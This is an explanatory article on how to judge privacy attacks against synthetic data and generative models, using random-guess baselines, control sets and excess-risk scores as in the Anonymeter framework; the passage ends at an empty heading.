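# Random-guess and control-data baselines for privacy attacks on generative models

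## Why does a privacy attack's success rate not measure leakage?

A *generative model* is a program that learns from examples, its *training data*, to produce new examples of the same kind. Language models write text, image generators make pictures, and tabular generators produce rows like those in a real table of patients, customers or census respondents. De Cristofaro (2023), in *Synthetic Data*, gives the example of a model that learns what horses look like from many pictures and can then make a realistic picture of a horse that never existed.

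To share sensitive records, organisations train a model called a tabular generator on the real table and share its output, the *synthetic data*, in place of the original. Britain's National Health Service piloted this with records of emergency-room visits, and *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists government projects in the US, the UK and Israel that do the same with census data. The synthetic rows should preserve the patterns in the real table without describing the real individuals in it. But a model can *overfit*, meaning that it learns particular training records as well as the patterns they share, and some of its output may then repeat a real record exactly or almost exactly.

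To find out how much a model reveals about the people or documents in its training data, researchers play the role of an outside attacker, make a series of guesses, and count how many are right. The resulting success rate does not by itself measure leakage, because some guesses are right by luck and others are right because people resemble one another. Guesses based on resemblance would have been right just as often for people whose records were never in the training data.

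### What the attacker holds

A *member* is a record or text that was in the training data, and a *non-member* is one that was not. The attacker does not see the training data, only something derived from it. At minimum, this is a single synthetic table. With *black-box* access, the attacker can query the model, for instance through a web interface, and collect as much output as they like. With *white-box* access, they have the model, including its parameters. Ganev and De Cristofaro observe that until about 2022 providers mostly released one synthetic dataset and discarded the model, while newer products let customers interact with the model directly.

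Attackers may also have side information, such as the training algorithm or a similar dataset. They often know something about the *target*, the person or text they want to learn about. For example, a neighbour knows someone's sex, age and postcode. In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022), the simulated attacker has the complete synthetic table and, for some attacks, a few true facts about each target, but no access to the model. Several examples below come from the paper's software, Anonymeter.

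### Five attacks

In *membership inference*, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) explains that the attack exploits overfitting: a model tends to behave differently on its training data than on other data, so the attacker can guess by comparing some observable signal with a threshold. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), where the guess is "Alex's record was in the data behind this release". The data describe the members of a rowing club, so anyone who learns that Alex is in the data learns that Alex belongs to the club. If the data came from a study of patients with one disease, learning this would reveal Alex's diagnosis.

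*Attribute inference* uses known facts about a person to guess an unknown one. In an example from Giomi and colleagues, the attacker knows that the target is male, 65 years old and lives in ZIP code 30305, and guesses that he has had four heart attacks. A simple method is to find the synthetic row that best matches the known facts and read the missing value from it.

*Singling out* means finding a description that fits exactly one record in the original data. For example, an attacker might guess that there is exactly one man of 65 in ZIP code 30305 with four heart attacks. The guess is right if the original table holds exactly one such record. The attacker then has no name but has isolated a person, which can be a first step towards other attacks. Anonymeter searches the synthetic table for combinations of values that occur only once, because a combination that is unique there may also be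 unique in the original.

*Linkability* is the possibility of telling that two separate pieces of data belong to the same person. Suppose one outside table lists sex and ZIP code, and another lists age and number of heart attacks. The attacker uses the synthetic table, which has all four columns, to guess which row in the first table and which row in the second describe the same person. Researchers disagree about how to test this. Ganev and De Cristofaro use membership inference as a stand-in because it ties a record to the training data. Giomi and colleagues object that linkability is the stronger breach, because a successful link implies membership, but establishing membership doesn't tell the attacker which records belong to the target.

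*Extraction* means getting a model to output a training item it has memorised. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) uses the term only for exact memorised data and applies it to language models and to diffusion models, the usual type of image generator. For example, an attacker prompts a language model, receives a passage containing a name and a telephone number, and guesses that the passage appears word for word in a training document. Carlini and colleagues showed that such queries can succeed and reveal personal information, according to a review of earlier attacks in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026).

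### Scoring an attack

Suppose an attacker runs membership inference on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The method scores each record, and the attacker flags as a member every record that scores above some threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 60 + 980 out of 2,000, or 52%. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that are members, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. *Recall*, usually called the *true-positive rate* (TPR) in membership inference, is the share of members that the attacker flags, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

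All four figures change with the threshold, but the *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores rank members against non-members no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every member scores above every non-member.

The same attack can look harmless or alarming depending on the measure used. An accuracy of 52% makes the attack look almost harmless, yet three out of four of its flags are correct. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) finds the same problem in well-known attacks. When Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymised Netflix ratings to named people, they reached very high confidence for only 2 of 50 targets. Cohen re-identified 3 of 135 targets with high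 confidence in data from the online-course platform edX. Averaging over all the targets could make both datasets look safe, even though a few people were badly exposed.

Precision has its own weakness, because it depends on the ratio of members to non-members. If the attacker in the table faced 9,000 non-members instead of 1,000, the same 2% false-positive rate would produce 180 wrong flags, and precision would fall from 75% to 25% even though the TPR and FPR had not changed.

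For attribute inference, Francis defines recall as the share of targets on which the attacker makes a guess, whether right or wrong. If the unflagged records in the table counted as abstentions, recall in this sense would be 80 out of 2,000, or 4%.

### The construction workers

These figures all count correct guesses, regardless of why they were correct. Francis illustrates the problem with an invented case. A data owner releases an anonymised dataset of people and their professions. An attacker who knows that certain targets are construction workers uses the release to predict their sex, and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker could do as well without the release by always answering "male", so the high success rate does not by itself show a severe breach.

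Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 construction workers, 980 men and 20 women. An attacker who always guesses "male" is right about the men and wrong about the women, whose sex could not be inferred from their profession. Nobody in the dataset has lost privacy, because the attacker would have made the same guess about a construction worker who was not in it.

Whether the attack *appears* to succeed depends on the baseline. Francis considers two baselines. The first predicts sex from the overall distribution of men and women, ignoring profession, and might be right 50% of the time. The attack beats it by 48 percentage points, which might lead the data owner to withhold a useful and harmless dataset. The second takes profession into account and is right 98% of the time without the attack, so the attack has no advantage over it.

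The raw success rate can also understate leakage. A second attacker might get all the men right and also correctly identify 15 of the 20 women, because the release happens to reproduce those women's rows. This attacker would score 995 out of 1,000, or 99.5%. That is only 1.5 points higher than the first attacker, who learned nothing about any particular person, even though the second exposed 15 people.

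### Luck, population patterns and record-specific information

A correct guess can have three sources. The first is luck. A coin toss gets the sex of about half the targets right. Luck also produces isolated correct guesses that the attacker can't use. The EDPB gives the example of someone who tries to infer the salaries of all employees in a large organisation, succeeds for only one, and can only guess which one. The EDPB considers this technique too ineffective to count against the data.

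An attack can also succeed by using a pattern that holds across the whole population, for members and non-members alike. Giomi and colleagues call this *generic* information and point out that it makes anonymised data useful. In the best-known example, studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that the 40-year-old Mr S. smokes can infer that his risk of cancer is raised. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue that this inference cannot have violated his privacy, since researchers had established the link before he was born, and that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

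Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and places of residence, using US census data. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection applied to the data as without it, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the protection might be incomplete. Bun and colleagues reply that this result is to be expected, because the predictor captures a relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity. A voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction even if nothing else about them has changed.

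The rest is *record-specific* information, which the attacker can get only because the target's own record was in the training data. The 15 women in the example above lost this kind of information. The EDPB describes a direct test for it, which uses the original dataset and a copy without any data on one man, John Smith. The tester puts both versions through the same process, whether anonymisation or model training, and tries to infer the same fact about John Smith from each result. If the inference works only when his record is included, that record is the source, but if it works equally well both times, it cannot have come from his data, because the second version contained none.

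"Leakage" usually means this record-specific part, mainly because, as Francis puts it, a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and who are independent of the people who are. (Independence matters because two holders of a joint bank account, for example, have nearly the same data, so one holder's record reveals the other's.) If an attack works as well on outsiders as on members, it draws on something other than the members' records. A more practical reason, which Ganev and De Cristofaro note, is that banning statistical inference would contradict the purpose of synthetic data, which is to preserve the statistics of the real data.

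European regulators are moving towards the same position. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, open for comment until 30 October 2026, an inference about a person counts against a dataset only if it relies on that dataset and nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. For example, a bank may learn from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and apply this to a new applicant who was never in the records. The dataset can still count as anonymous, even if the applicant is refused a loan. Whether such population inference is itself a harm is a separate question.

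An attack can succeed through luck, population patterns or information specific to a record, and each source requires a different comparison. A *random-guess baseline* is the success rate of guesses that use neither the model's output nor any knowledge of the target, so it shows how often an attack would succeed by luck alone. To measure how much population patterns contribute, a *no-model baseline* gives the success rate of the best prediction anyone could make from general data, without the attacked model or release. To isolate the record-specific part, researchers repeat the same attack on a *control set* of non-members from the same distribution as the members. The *excess risk* is the amount by which the success rate on members exceeds the success rate on the control set. Anonymeter runs the attack, a random version of it and a control version side by side for this purpose.

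The no-model baseline and the control set can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a release contains the first evidence that smoking causes cancer. An attacker who has the release will do better than a forecaster who relies on older knowledge, so the attack beats that no-model baseline. But the finding helps the attacker just as much with smokers outside the dataset, so the attack does no better on members than on the control set, and there is no excess risk.

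In membership inference, an attack's success rate can mislead when members and non-members differ in some visible way. For instance, if all the non-members are newer documents, an attacker could separate the two groups by date without using the model. A *blind baseline*, a classifier that separates the groups without the model, measures how well an attacker could do from such differences alone.

The same problem arises when language models output personal details. A model that outputs a correct e-mail address may have memorised it or built it from the person's name and their employer's usual format. *Hidden Risks of Jev* also reviews work by Staab and colleagues, who showed that language models can infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in a text. Such a guess can be right even if the person who wrote the text appears nowhere in the training data.

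## What does beating random guessing prove?

If an attack beats random guessing by a clear margin, luck does not explain its success. The correct guesses may still rest on patterns that hold for everyone, because a random guesser does not use them. But if the experimenter sets the secret at random, population patterns cannot help the attacker, and any success above chance comes from the target's own record. Either conclusion requires the correct chance rate, which differs between types of attack.

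### How to compute chance

In attribute inference, an attacker who picks uniformly among m possible values is right with probability 1/m, however common each value is. An attacker who knows the most common value can do better by always guessing it. risksyn's *Risk Modeling*, the guide to a software library for synthetic data, gives the example of a gene mutation with 10 possible values, the most common of which has a share of 1/4. A uniform guess is right 10% of the time, but the guide sets the baseline at 25%.

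In membership inference, an attacker who flags 2% of all records at random will flag about 2% of the members and 2% of the non-members, so the true-positive rate will about equal the false-positive rate. The accuracy of guessing depends on what share of the records are members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a guesser who ignores the records is right about 50% of the time. If only one record in ten is a member, answering "non-member" every time gives 90% accuracy.

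For linkability, Anonymeter finds the k synthetic rows closest to the target's columns from the first outside table, does the same for the second table, and counts a successful link if the two sets share a row. If an attacker instead draws both sets at random from n synthetic rows, each row in the first set has a probability of k/n of also being in the second, so the probability of an overlap is about k²/n when k is small. With 50,000 synthetic rows and k = 1, that is 1 in 50,000, so 2,000 random guesses will usually produce no link. With k = 10, it is 1 in 500, and 2,000 guesses will produce about four links.

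Chance plays a much larger part in singling out. Suppose a description fits a share w of the population, and the original table holds n people drawn at random from it. The description fits a given person and no one else in the table with probability w·(1−w)^(n−1). Any of the n people could be that person, so the description singles someone out with probability n·w·(1−w)^(n−1). Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, apply this to 365 random Americans. The description "born on 15 March" fits about one person in 365, so it has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one of them, even if the attacker has seen no data.

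The formula peaks at w = 1/n and falls steeply on both sides, because a broader description tends to fit several people and a narrower one usually fits nobody.

| Description, for a table of 365 people | Share it fits (w) | Chance of singling someone out |
|---|---|---|
| Born in one particular week | 7 in 365 | 0.6% |
| Born on one particular day | 1 in 365 | 37% |
| The same, plus a trait that 1 person in 10 has | 1 in 3,650 | 9% |
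| The same day, plus a trait that 1 person in 1,000 has | 1 in 365,000 | 0.1% |

Cohen and Nissim therefore compare an attack's success rate with chance for equally specific descriptions. Their example is an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time with descriptions like "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist". This rate is well below 37%, but chance for such a specific description is close to zero. With a fixed baseline of 37%, even a release that printed the first row of the original table 20% of the time would look safe.

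Cohen and Nissim used the same reasoning to refute official guidance on *k-anonymity*, a method that coarsens a table until every row looks the same as at least k−1 others. The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. Cohen and Nissim start from the published description of one group of k rows, which is often so specific that it would fit hardly anyone else in the population. They then add a condition that fits about one person in k. The combined description singles out one person about 37% of the time, while a random guess this narrow would have a negligible chance of doing so.

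risksyn suggests a different figure. For an attacker who wants to single out one of 1,000 candidate records, it sets the baseline at 1 in 1,000, which is the chance of picking one particular record. For a narrow description, Cohen and Nissim's formula gives a figure that low only if the description fits about one person in a million, so risksyn's baseline is far too low for an attacker who uses descriptions like the birthday.

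Guessing a birthday can single someone out even when no data is released, so a rule against all singling out would forbid even publishing nothing. In *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) require any anonymisation rule to permit a process that outputs "0" whatever the data. A rule on singling out can meet that requirement only if it allows for singling out that happens by chance.

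### Void attacks

To use the singling-out formula, a tester must know w, which depends on the whole population. Giomi and colleagues avoid needing w by running a random attack, which they call *naive*, and counting how often it succeeds. The naive attack uses the synthetic table only to learn which values each column can take. For attribute inference, it picks a possible value at random. For linkability, it draws synthetic rows at random. For singling out, it combines random conditions, such as "age at least 40" and "ZIP code other than 30305".

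In the singling-out comparison, the main attack submits only descriptions that fit exactly one synthetic row, about 24% of those it generates, while the naive attack submits all of its descriptions. This filter favours descriptions of roughly the right rarity to single someone out by luck, near the peak of the formula, so the main attack could beat the naive attack without learning anything about a real person. In Giomi and colleagues' experiments, the main attack's lead shrank as the descriptions grew longer, because longer random descriptions were more likely to single someone out by luck.

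If the naive attack does at least as well as the main attack, Anonymeter treats the result as void and warns the user to exclude it. A void result is not evidence of safety, because the attacker may have had too few facts about the targets or facts unrelated to the secret, or the synthetic data may have been poor enough to mislead the attacker. If testers counted these failures as "no risk", they could make any dataset look safe by attacking it badly. Anonymeter's documentation therefore calls the naive attack a sanity check that the main attack must pass before anyone trusts the results.

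Giomi and colleagues attacked synthetic versions of three datasets, generated with CTGAN and DPCTGAN. CTGAN is a neural-network generator for tables, and DPCTGAN is a version with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the output. They ran the attacks under many settings, varying, for example, how many facts the attacker had. The table gives the share of settings in which the main attack beat the naive one.

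| Original data | Generator | Singling out | Linkability | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (census extract) | CTGAN | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Adults (census extract) | DPCTGAN | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| Texas hospital records | CTGAN | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Texas hospital records | DPCTGAN | 24% | 41% | 60% |
| 1940 US Census | CTGAN | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| 1940 US Census | DPCTGAN | 88% | 73% | 85% |

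On the Texas data, the share of valid singling-out attacks fell from 84% to 24% with differential privacy. The private version was also less accurate, scoring 71 out of 100 for similarity to the original statistics against 88 for ordinary CTGAN, so the attacker had worse data to work with. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that differential privacy gave protection. In the settings where the attack did beat random guessing, the measured singling-out risk was about as high for the private version as for the ordinary one.

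The rule is also lenient, because the main attack passes if it beats random guessing by any margin. An attack with no information has a nearly even chance of outscoring a random guesser, so it would pass in up to half of the settings. Ties count as void, which lowers the figure somewhat. The linkability results for DPCTGAN on the Adults and Texas data, 52% and 41%, are about what chance would produce.

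### How large a lead must be

To show how far luck could have moved a result, Anonymeter reports each success rate with a *Wilson interval*. For S correct guesses out of N, the interval is centred on

(S + z²/2) / (N + z²)

and extends in each direction by

z / (N + z²) × √( S·(N − S)/N + z²/4 ),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simplest textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero when an attack has no successes, as if the tester had proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 2,000 guesses runs from 0 to about 0.2%. This matters for linkability, where correct links are rare.

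Giomi and colleagues made 2,000 guesses in each setting. Suppose the main attack gets 110 of them right and the naive attack gets 90. The Wilson estimates are 5.6% ± 1.0 for the main attack and 4.6% ± 0.9 for the naive one. The difference, which Giomi and colleagues call the *strength* of the attack, is 1.0 percentage point. To get its margin of error, they square the two margins, add them and take the square root, which gives about 1.4 points here. The true difference could be between about −0.4 and +2.4 points, so luck could explain the result, even though the attack counts as valid under Anonymeter's rule.

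If the naive attack made 90 correct guesses, the main attack would need at least 118 for the whole interval to be above zero. A 1-point lead would also be clear if the rates stayed the same over 20,000 guesses, with 1,100 correct for the main attack and 900 for the naive one, because the margin of error would shrink to about 0.4 points.

The calculation assumes that guesses succeed or fail independently, and it covers only one comparison at a time. Giomi and colleagues computed 3,460 risk estimates for attribute inference. If none of those attacks had used any information, about 87 (2.5%) would still have beaten the naive attack by more than the margin of error. A tester who tries many settings and reports only the best one can therefore expect to find a "significant" attack on harmless data.

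A statistically clear lead over random guessing can also look misleadingly small. risksyn warns against judging the lead in percentage points alone when the baseline is very low. For example, a 5-point lead over a baseline of 0.1% means the attacker succeeds 5.1% of the time, or 51 times as often as by chance.

### When the experimenter randomises the secret

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether a target's record goes into the training data. Nothing about the target or the population predicts the toss, so an attacker without the release can do no better than 50%. Random guessing is therefore the right comparison in this design.

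In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) tested membership inference by building 100 test datasets of 1,000 records for each target and including the target in each dataset with a probability of 50%. They trained a generator on each dataset and gave the attacker 1,000 synthetic records from that generator. The attacker also had the target's record and knew how the generators had been trained, but had no other real data.

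The attacker first trains a similar generator on the synthetic records and uses it to produce more. They assemble 2,000 practice datasets, known as *shadow* datasets, from the new records and put the target's record into about half of them. They then train a generator on each shadow dataset and collect its output. Since they know which shadow datasets contained the target, they can train a classifier to recognise the traces the target leaves in the output. Finally, they apply the classifier to the real release.

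This attacker was right 62.8% of the time, averaged over two census datasets and two types of generator. For a single target with 100 test datasets, 63 correct answers give a Wilson interval of about 53% to 72%, so even one typical target would be enough to rule out chance. Because membership was random, the extra 12.8 points must come from the effect of the target's record on the synthetic data. However, this average covers only unusual people. Guépin and colleagues attacked the ten records in each dataset that differed most from their five nearest neighbours, because such records are the most vulnerable.

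Training a new generator for every coin toss takes a lot of computation. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes a design in which the tester creates extra records, or *canaries*, and adds only some of them to the training data. The attacker sees the synthetic data and guesses which canaries were included. If a coin toss decides whether to include each canary, random guessing again has a 50% chance of being right, and a single training run yields one guess per canary.

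For attribute inference, the experimenter can randomise the attribute itself. In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) started with 1,000 real records and picked a random target whose known attributes matched nobody else's. They replaced the target's secret yes-or-no value with the result of a fair coin toss before training the generator. The attacker received the synthetic data and all the real columns except the secret one, and had to guess the result of the toss.

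The attack uses the synthetic table as a source of slightly inaccurate statistics, so it can work even if no synthetic row resembles the target. Suppose the secret is whether someone has a college degree. The attacker uses the synthetic data to answer many questions such as "of the people who are married and employed, what share have a degree?" The attacker already knows which people in the real table are married and employed, and can use each answer to estimate how many of those people have a degree. The attacker then uses *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, to find the secret column for all 1,000 people that fits the answers with the least total error, and reads off the target's value.

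Annamalai and colleagues ran 500 trials for each combination of dataset and generator. The attack did best against the RAP generator when the attacker had a million synthetic records. It guessed the toss correctly 94.8% of the time on records of fire-department call-outs and 87.4% of the time on US census survey data, where the secret was sex. These figures fell to 73.0% and 72.2% with 1,000 synthetic records, and to 54.8% and 55.4% with 100. The last two are barely distinguishable from chance with 500 trials, because the Wilson interval for 54.8% begins at 50.4%.

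The coin toss makes 50% a fair baseline for these results. In the earlier construction-worker example, an attacker who always answers "male" is right 98% of the time. If the experimenter redraws the target's sex by coin toss before training, that answer, like any other prediction from the target's profession, age or address, is right only half the time. An attacker who scores 94.8% must have recovered the toss from the release, and the toss could have reached the release only through the target's record.

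The same attack stayed close to 50% against CTGAN. As with a void attack, this does not show that CTGAN protects the people in its training data. Its synthetic tables had an average error above 20% at every size that Annamalai and colleagues tried, so they were of little use to attackers or legitimate users. Another attack might also do better. Two older methods scored up to 9.6 points lower than linear reconstruction against RAP, so a tester who used only those would have underestimated the leak.

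To randomise an attribute, the experimenter must be able to change the data and retrain the generator, so the method cannot test a table that is already public or a model that someone else has trained. Redrawing the attribute also makes each record partly artificial, and the results measure how much the generator leaks about these altered records. A real attacker could combine that leak with population patterns and be right more often.

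### When the secret keeps its real value

Most tests leave the secrets as they are. If an attack then beats random guessing, it uses some information, but that may be only how common each value is. For example, if 1% of people have a disease, a uniform guess between "yes" and "no" is right 50% of the time. If the synthetic data reproduce the 1% rate, an attacker who ignores everything about the target and copies the value from a random synthetic row is right with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%.

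The attack beats uniform guessing by 48 points, and with 2,000 guesses the margin of error would be tiny. Yet it would have given the same answers about any other target, and it is less accurate than always answering "no", which is right 99% of the time. The more unevenly the values are spread, the easier it is to beat a uniform guess without learning anything about anyone.

Annamalai and colleagues report that Jayaraman and colleagues examined a standard test of attribute inference in which the target keeps its real value, and found that always guessing the most common value beat three published attacks previously considered state of the art.

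Guessing the most common value is still a weak baseline if the attacker knows something relevant about the target. In the construction worker example, knowing the targets' profession was enough to beat this baseline by 48 points. To detect such links between attributes, a tester must either compare the attack with a predictor that uses the same known attributes or run the attack on people who were never in the data.

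## How is a control set built, and how is excess risk computed?

Anonymeter needs three tables: the original records used to train the generator, the synthetic records, and a control set of original records left out of training. The tester has to split the original data at random before training, train the generator on one part only, and then run the same attack on both parts.

Holding records back for the control set leaves fewer for training. Giomi and colleagues measured the effect by training CTGAN on 10% to 99% of the original records. The quality of the synthetic data fell only mildly as the training set shrank, and it hardly changed when the control set was below 20% of the records. The control set needs about as many records as the attacker has targets. For 2,000 targets from a table of 50,000, that is 4% of the records, and they found no measurable loss of quality at that size. Withholding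 records may reduce quality more when the dataset is very small or when its users care about rare cases.

The data owner should release the same table that the tester attacked. If the owner retrains the generator on all the records, the people in the control set become members too, and the measured risk does not apply to the new generator's output.

### How the three attacks guess

For singling out, Anonymeter has two ways to write descriptions. The *univariate* method uses one column at a time. If a value occurs only once in a synthetic column, the attacker guesses that exactly one real person has it. For a numerical column, the attacker guesses that exactly one real person has a value at or below the smallest synthetic value, and exactly one has a value at or above the largest. These guesses can detect careless processing, such as copying real addresses or scaling synthetic numbers to fit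 the real minimum and maximum.

The *multivariate* method picks a random synthetic row and a random set of columns, and turns the row's values in those columns into a description. Categories stay as they are. A number becomes "at least this much" if it is at or above the column's median and "at most this much" if it is below, so that fewer people meet the condition. One such description, from census data, covers husbands of Asian or Pacific Islander origin from the Philippines with a bachelor's degree and a capital loss of at least $1,902. The attacker keeps the description if it fits exactly one synthetic row. The tester then checks the same list against the training part and the control set, and reports the result of whichever method finds the higher risk.

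The linkability attack checks whether the same synthetic row is closest to both pieces of a target's record. Each categorical value that differs adds 1 to the distance, and each numeric value adds a fraction between 0 and 1 that grows with the difference. Comparing the 10 closest rows instead of only the closest allows for generators that blur individual records. The tester repeats the search for targets from the control set.

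For attribute inference, the attacker uses the same distance measure to choose a synthetic row, then copies the secret value from it. A guess is correct if it matches a categorical value exactly or falls within a set tolerance of a numerical one. Giomi and colleagues expect the exact tolerance to matter little because it is the same for members and the control set.

These three attacks match the Article 29 Working Party's three criteria for anonymous data. Experts at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, reviewed Anonymeter and found no reason why it could not test those criteria. They left the data owner to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Francis considers the singling-out and linkability attacks largely redundant, because in practice the attacker ends up inferring attributes.

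### From two success rates to one score

Let r_train be the attack's success rate on members and r_control its success rate on the control set. Anonymeter divides the excess risk, r_train − r_control, by the largest difference that was possible:

R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control)

In an example from Giomi and colleagues, an attacker makes 100 guesses about members and 100 about the control set, and gets 90 and 80 right, respectively. Population patterns can explain 80 of the 90 correct guesses about members, which leaves 10. A perfect attacker would have gotten all 100 right, 20 more than the control score, so R is 10/20, or 0.5.

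The division is easiest to justify when a generator copies some training records in full and leaks nothing about the rest. Suppose it copies half of them. Among 100 members, the attacker reads 50 secrets directly from the copies. For the other 50, the attacker relies on population patterns, which work 80% of the time, and gets another 40 right. The total is 90, and R equals 0.5, the share of records copied. The excess of 10 correct guesses over the 80 expected from population patterns alone understates the leak, because the attacker would have guessed 40 of the 50 copied secrets correctly without the copies.

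When a leak is spread less evenly, R is the share of the attacker's expected errors that the leak removed, rather than the share of people exposed. In the construction-worker example, the control success rate was 98%, so the attacker would be expected to make 20 errors per 1,000 people. The leaky release let the attacker avoid 15 of those errors, so R is 0.75, although the leak exposed only 15 people in 1,000.

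The same excess can therefore produce very different scores. In both columns of the table below, the attack does 2 percentage points better on members, and the attacker makes 2,000 guesses about each group. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| | Secret is hard to guess | Secret is easy to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Success on members | 30% | 98% |
| Success on control set | 28% | 96% |
| Excess risk, in points | 2 ± 2.8 | 2 ± 1.1 |
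| R | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |

When the secret is hard to guess, luck could explain the whole gap between members and the control set, but R is small at both ends of its range. When the secret is easy to guess, the attacker makes 40 errors on members and 80 on the control set, and luck is an unlikely explanation. But R depends on the ratio of these two small counts, so a few more or fewer errors change it a lot. The tester can be fairly sure that something leaked without knowing whether R is nearer 0.3 or 0.7.

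The margin of R follows from the margins of the two success rates, δ_train and δ_control, by the usual rule for combining independent errors:

δ_R ≈ √( δ_train² + (1 − R)² · δ_control² ) / (1 − r_control)

Estimates of excess risk become less reliable as control success rises, because the denominator is one minus the control success rate. At 28% control success, dividing by 0.72 multiplies errors in the numerator by only about 1.4, but at 96%, dividing by 0.04 multiplies them by 25.

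For this reason, Giomi and colleagues discarded every run in which control success exceeded 90%, which removed about 7% of the attribute-inference results for their Texas hospital records and 22% for the 1940 US Census. The rule avoids noisy scores, but it also removes cases like the construction workers, where nearly everyone is predictable and a leak harms the few who are not.

A tester can make more guesses instead. With 20,000 guesses about each group, the margin in the right-hand column would shrink from 0.19 to about 0.06. But for linkability and attribute inference, each guess needs its own target, so the control set would need 20,000 records, and the one for the Adults census extract had only 9,768.

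### What "same distribution" demands

The subtraction works only if the attack would do equally well on both groups without leakage. Random assignment ensures this apart from chance differences, which the margins of error account for. If a hospital instead trains on last year's patients and uses this year's as the control set, an attack may do worse on the control set merely because treatments have changed.

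The split has to come before any step that learns from the data, including the choice of settings. If a developer trains 50 versions of a generator and keeps the one whose output best matches the control records, those records have influenced the release.

Giomi and colleagues also assume that each record describes a different person and that the records are independent. Many real tables don't meet these assumptions. A table of hospital stays may hold several rows for one patient, and a random split of the rows can put one stay in the training set and another in the control set. The generator has then learned from data about a patient whom the tester treats as an outsider.

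This error makes R understate leakage. Suppose a generator has copied 30% of its training records, so R should be 0.30, but half of the control records have an identical twin in the training part. The generator has copied 30% of those twins, so the attacker can read off the secrets of 15% of the control set. The measured R falls to (0.30 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.18. Relatives cause a milder version of the same problem, because they share an address, an ethnicity and often a disease. The remedy is to put all of a person's records, or all of a household's, on the same side of the split.

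The tester should keep a control record that matches a training record if the two belong to different people who happen to have identical rows. In a table with few columns, many unrelated people look the same, and that resemblance is part of the population pattern the control set has to measure. Deleting every matching control record would leave people who are unusually hard to guess, so control success would fall and R would show leakage that was not there.

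Data preparation can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the tester rounds incomes to the nearest thousand in the training part but leaves them exact in the control set. An attack that needs exact matches will fail on the control set for reasons unrelated to privacy, making the excess risk look too high. The excess risk can look too low if the tester computes the range of incomes from the full table before splitting it. If the highest earner lands in the control set, their income still sets the upper limit of the synthetic data, and the attacker may single them out. The tester should therefore fix every range, category list and rounding rule on the training part and apply it unchanged to the control set.

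Finally, the attacker must know the same kinds of facts about both groups and choose targets in the same way. If they know ten attributes of each member, they must know the same ten attributes of each person in the control set. Anonymeter picks its targets at random, but a tester may prefer to attack unusual people, who are often the most exposed. The control targets must then be equally unusual, or the comparison will mix the effect of membership with the effect of being unusual.

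### Correcting singling out for size

The control set can be smaller than the training set when measuring linkability and attribute inference, because these attacks concern one target at a time. For singling out, the difference in size matters because whether a description fits exactly one person depends on how many people are in the table.

The Adults data had 39,074 records in the training part and 9,768 in the control set. The formula n·w·(1−w)^(n−1) gives the chance that a description singles someone out by luck. For a description that fits one person in 100,000, that chance is about 26% in the training part and 9% in the control set. A tester who compared these rates directly would report an R of 0.19 for a release that leaked nothing.

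Giomi and colleagues therefore estimate how many descriptions would have singled someone out in a control set as large as the training part. They cannot apply the formula directly, because they do not know what share w of the population each description fits. Instead, they count how many of the descriptions succeed in random samples of the control set, using ten sample sizes from 1,000 records up to the full set and five samples of each size. To these 50 counts they fit the curve

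S(n) = A · ∫ n·w·(1−w)^(n−1) dw, with w running from 0 to w_eff.

The curve is based on the assumption that the descriptions' shares are spread evenly between zero and an upper limit, w_eff. The constant A converts probabilities into counts. After w_eff and A are fitted, the number of successes in the control set is multiplied by S(N_train)/S(N_control), where N_train and N_control are the sizes of the training and control sets.

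In the example of one person in 100,000, the right factor would be about 3. About 177 of 2,000 such descriptions would succeed in the control set by luck. Multiplying by 3 gives roughly 530, which is also how many would succeed by luck in the training part, so the false excess disappears.

The fitted curve matched the measured counts closely on all three of Giomi and colleagues' datasets. But for a control set like the one for Adults, the tester has to extrapolate the curve to a table four times as large as any sample it was fitted to. A split into equal halves needs no correction. Giomi and colleagues had enough records to do this for the Texas and US Census data, with 50,000 in each part.

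### Testing the method on known leaks

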